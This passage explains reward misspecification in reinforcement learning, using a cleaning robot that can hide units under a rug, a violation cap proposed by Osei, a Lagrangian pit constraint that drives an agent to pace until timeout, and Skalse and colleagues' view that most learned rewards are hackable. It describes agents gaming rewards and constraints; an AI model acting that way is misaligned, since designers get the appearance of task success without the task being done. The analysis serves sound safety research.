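A termination rule does not impose a fixed penalty. The robot loses only the reward it could still have earned, so the rule deters it least when the task is nearly finished. If the first use of the rug ended the episode, a robot that covered a unit at the start would lose the chance to earn 3 more from the other units, but one that covered only the last unit would lose nothing, because no reward would be left to earn.

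To limit violations strictly, Osei proposes ending the episode or blocking the offending actions once the robot has committed a fixed number of violations, K. In this grid, every unit that the sensor counts as cleared is either delivered or counted as a violation, so the number delivered in any episode is at least the number cleared minus K. A robot that does nothing also satisfies this guarantee. Nobody has yet trained a robot under this limit.

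Constraints address a wrong reward but can make a stuck search worse. Suppose that, in the corridor with a step cost of 0.1, the designer allows the agent to fall into the pit in at most 10 percent of episodes. λ then acts as a termination penalty. When λ is between 8.5 and 10, the unskilled agent does best by trying for the goal, but it still falls into the pit 80 percent of the time, so λ keeps rising. Once λ exceeds 10, the agent does best by pacing until time runs out, which meets the limit but never reaches the goal.

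A constraint also covers only the violations that the designer thought to measure. Skalse and colleagues list constrained training and imitating demonstrations among the alternatives to relying on a reward alone. They expect almost all learned rewards to be hackable, and recommend training with them in a controlled setting and checking the resulting policy before using it.
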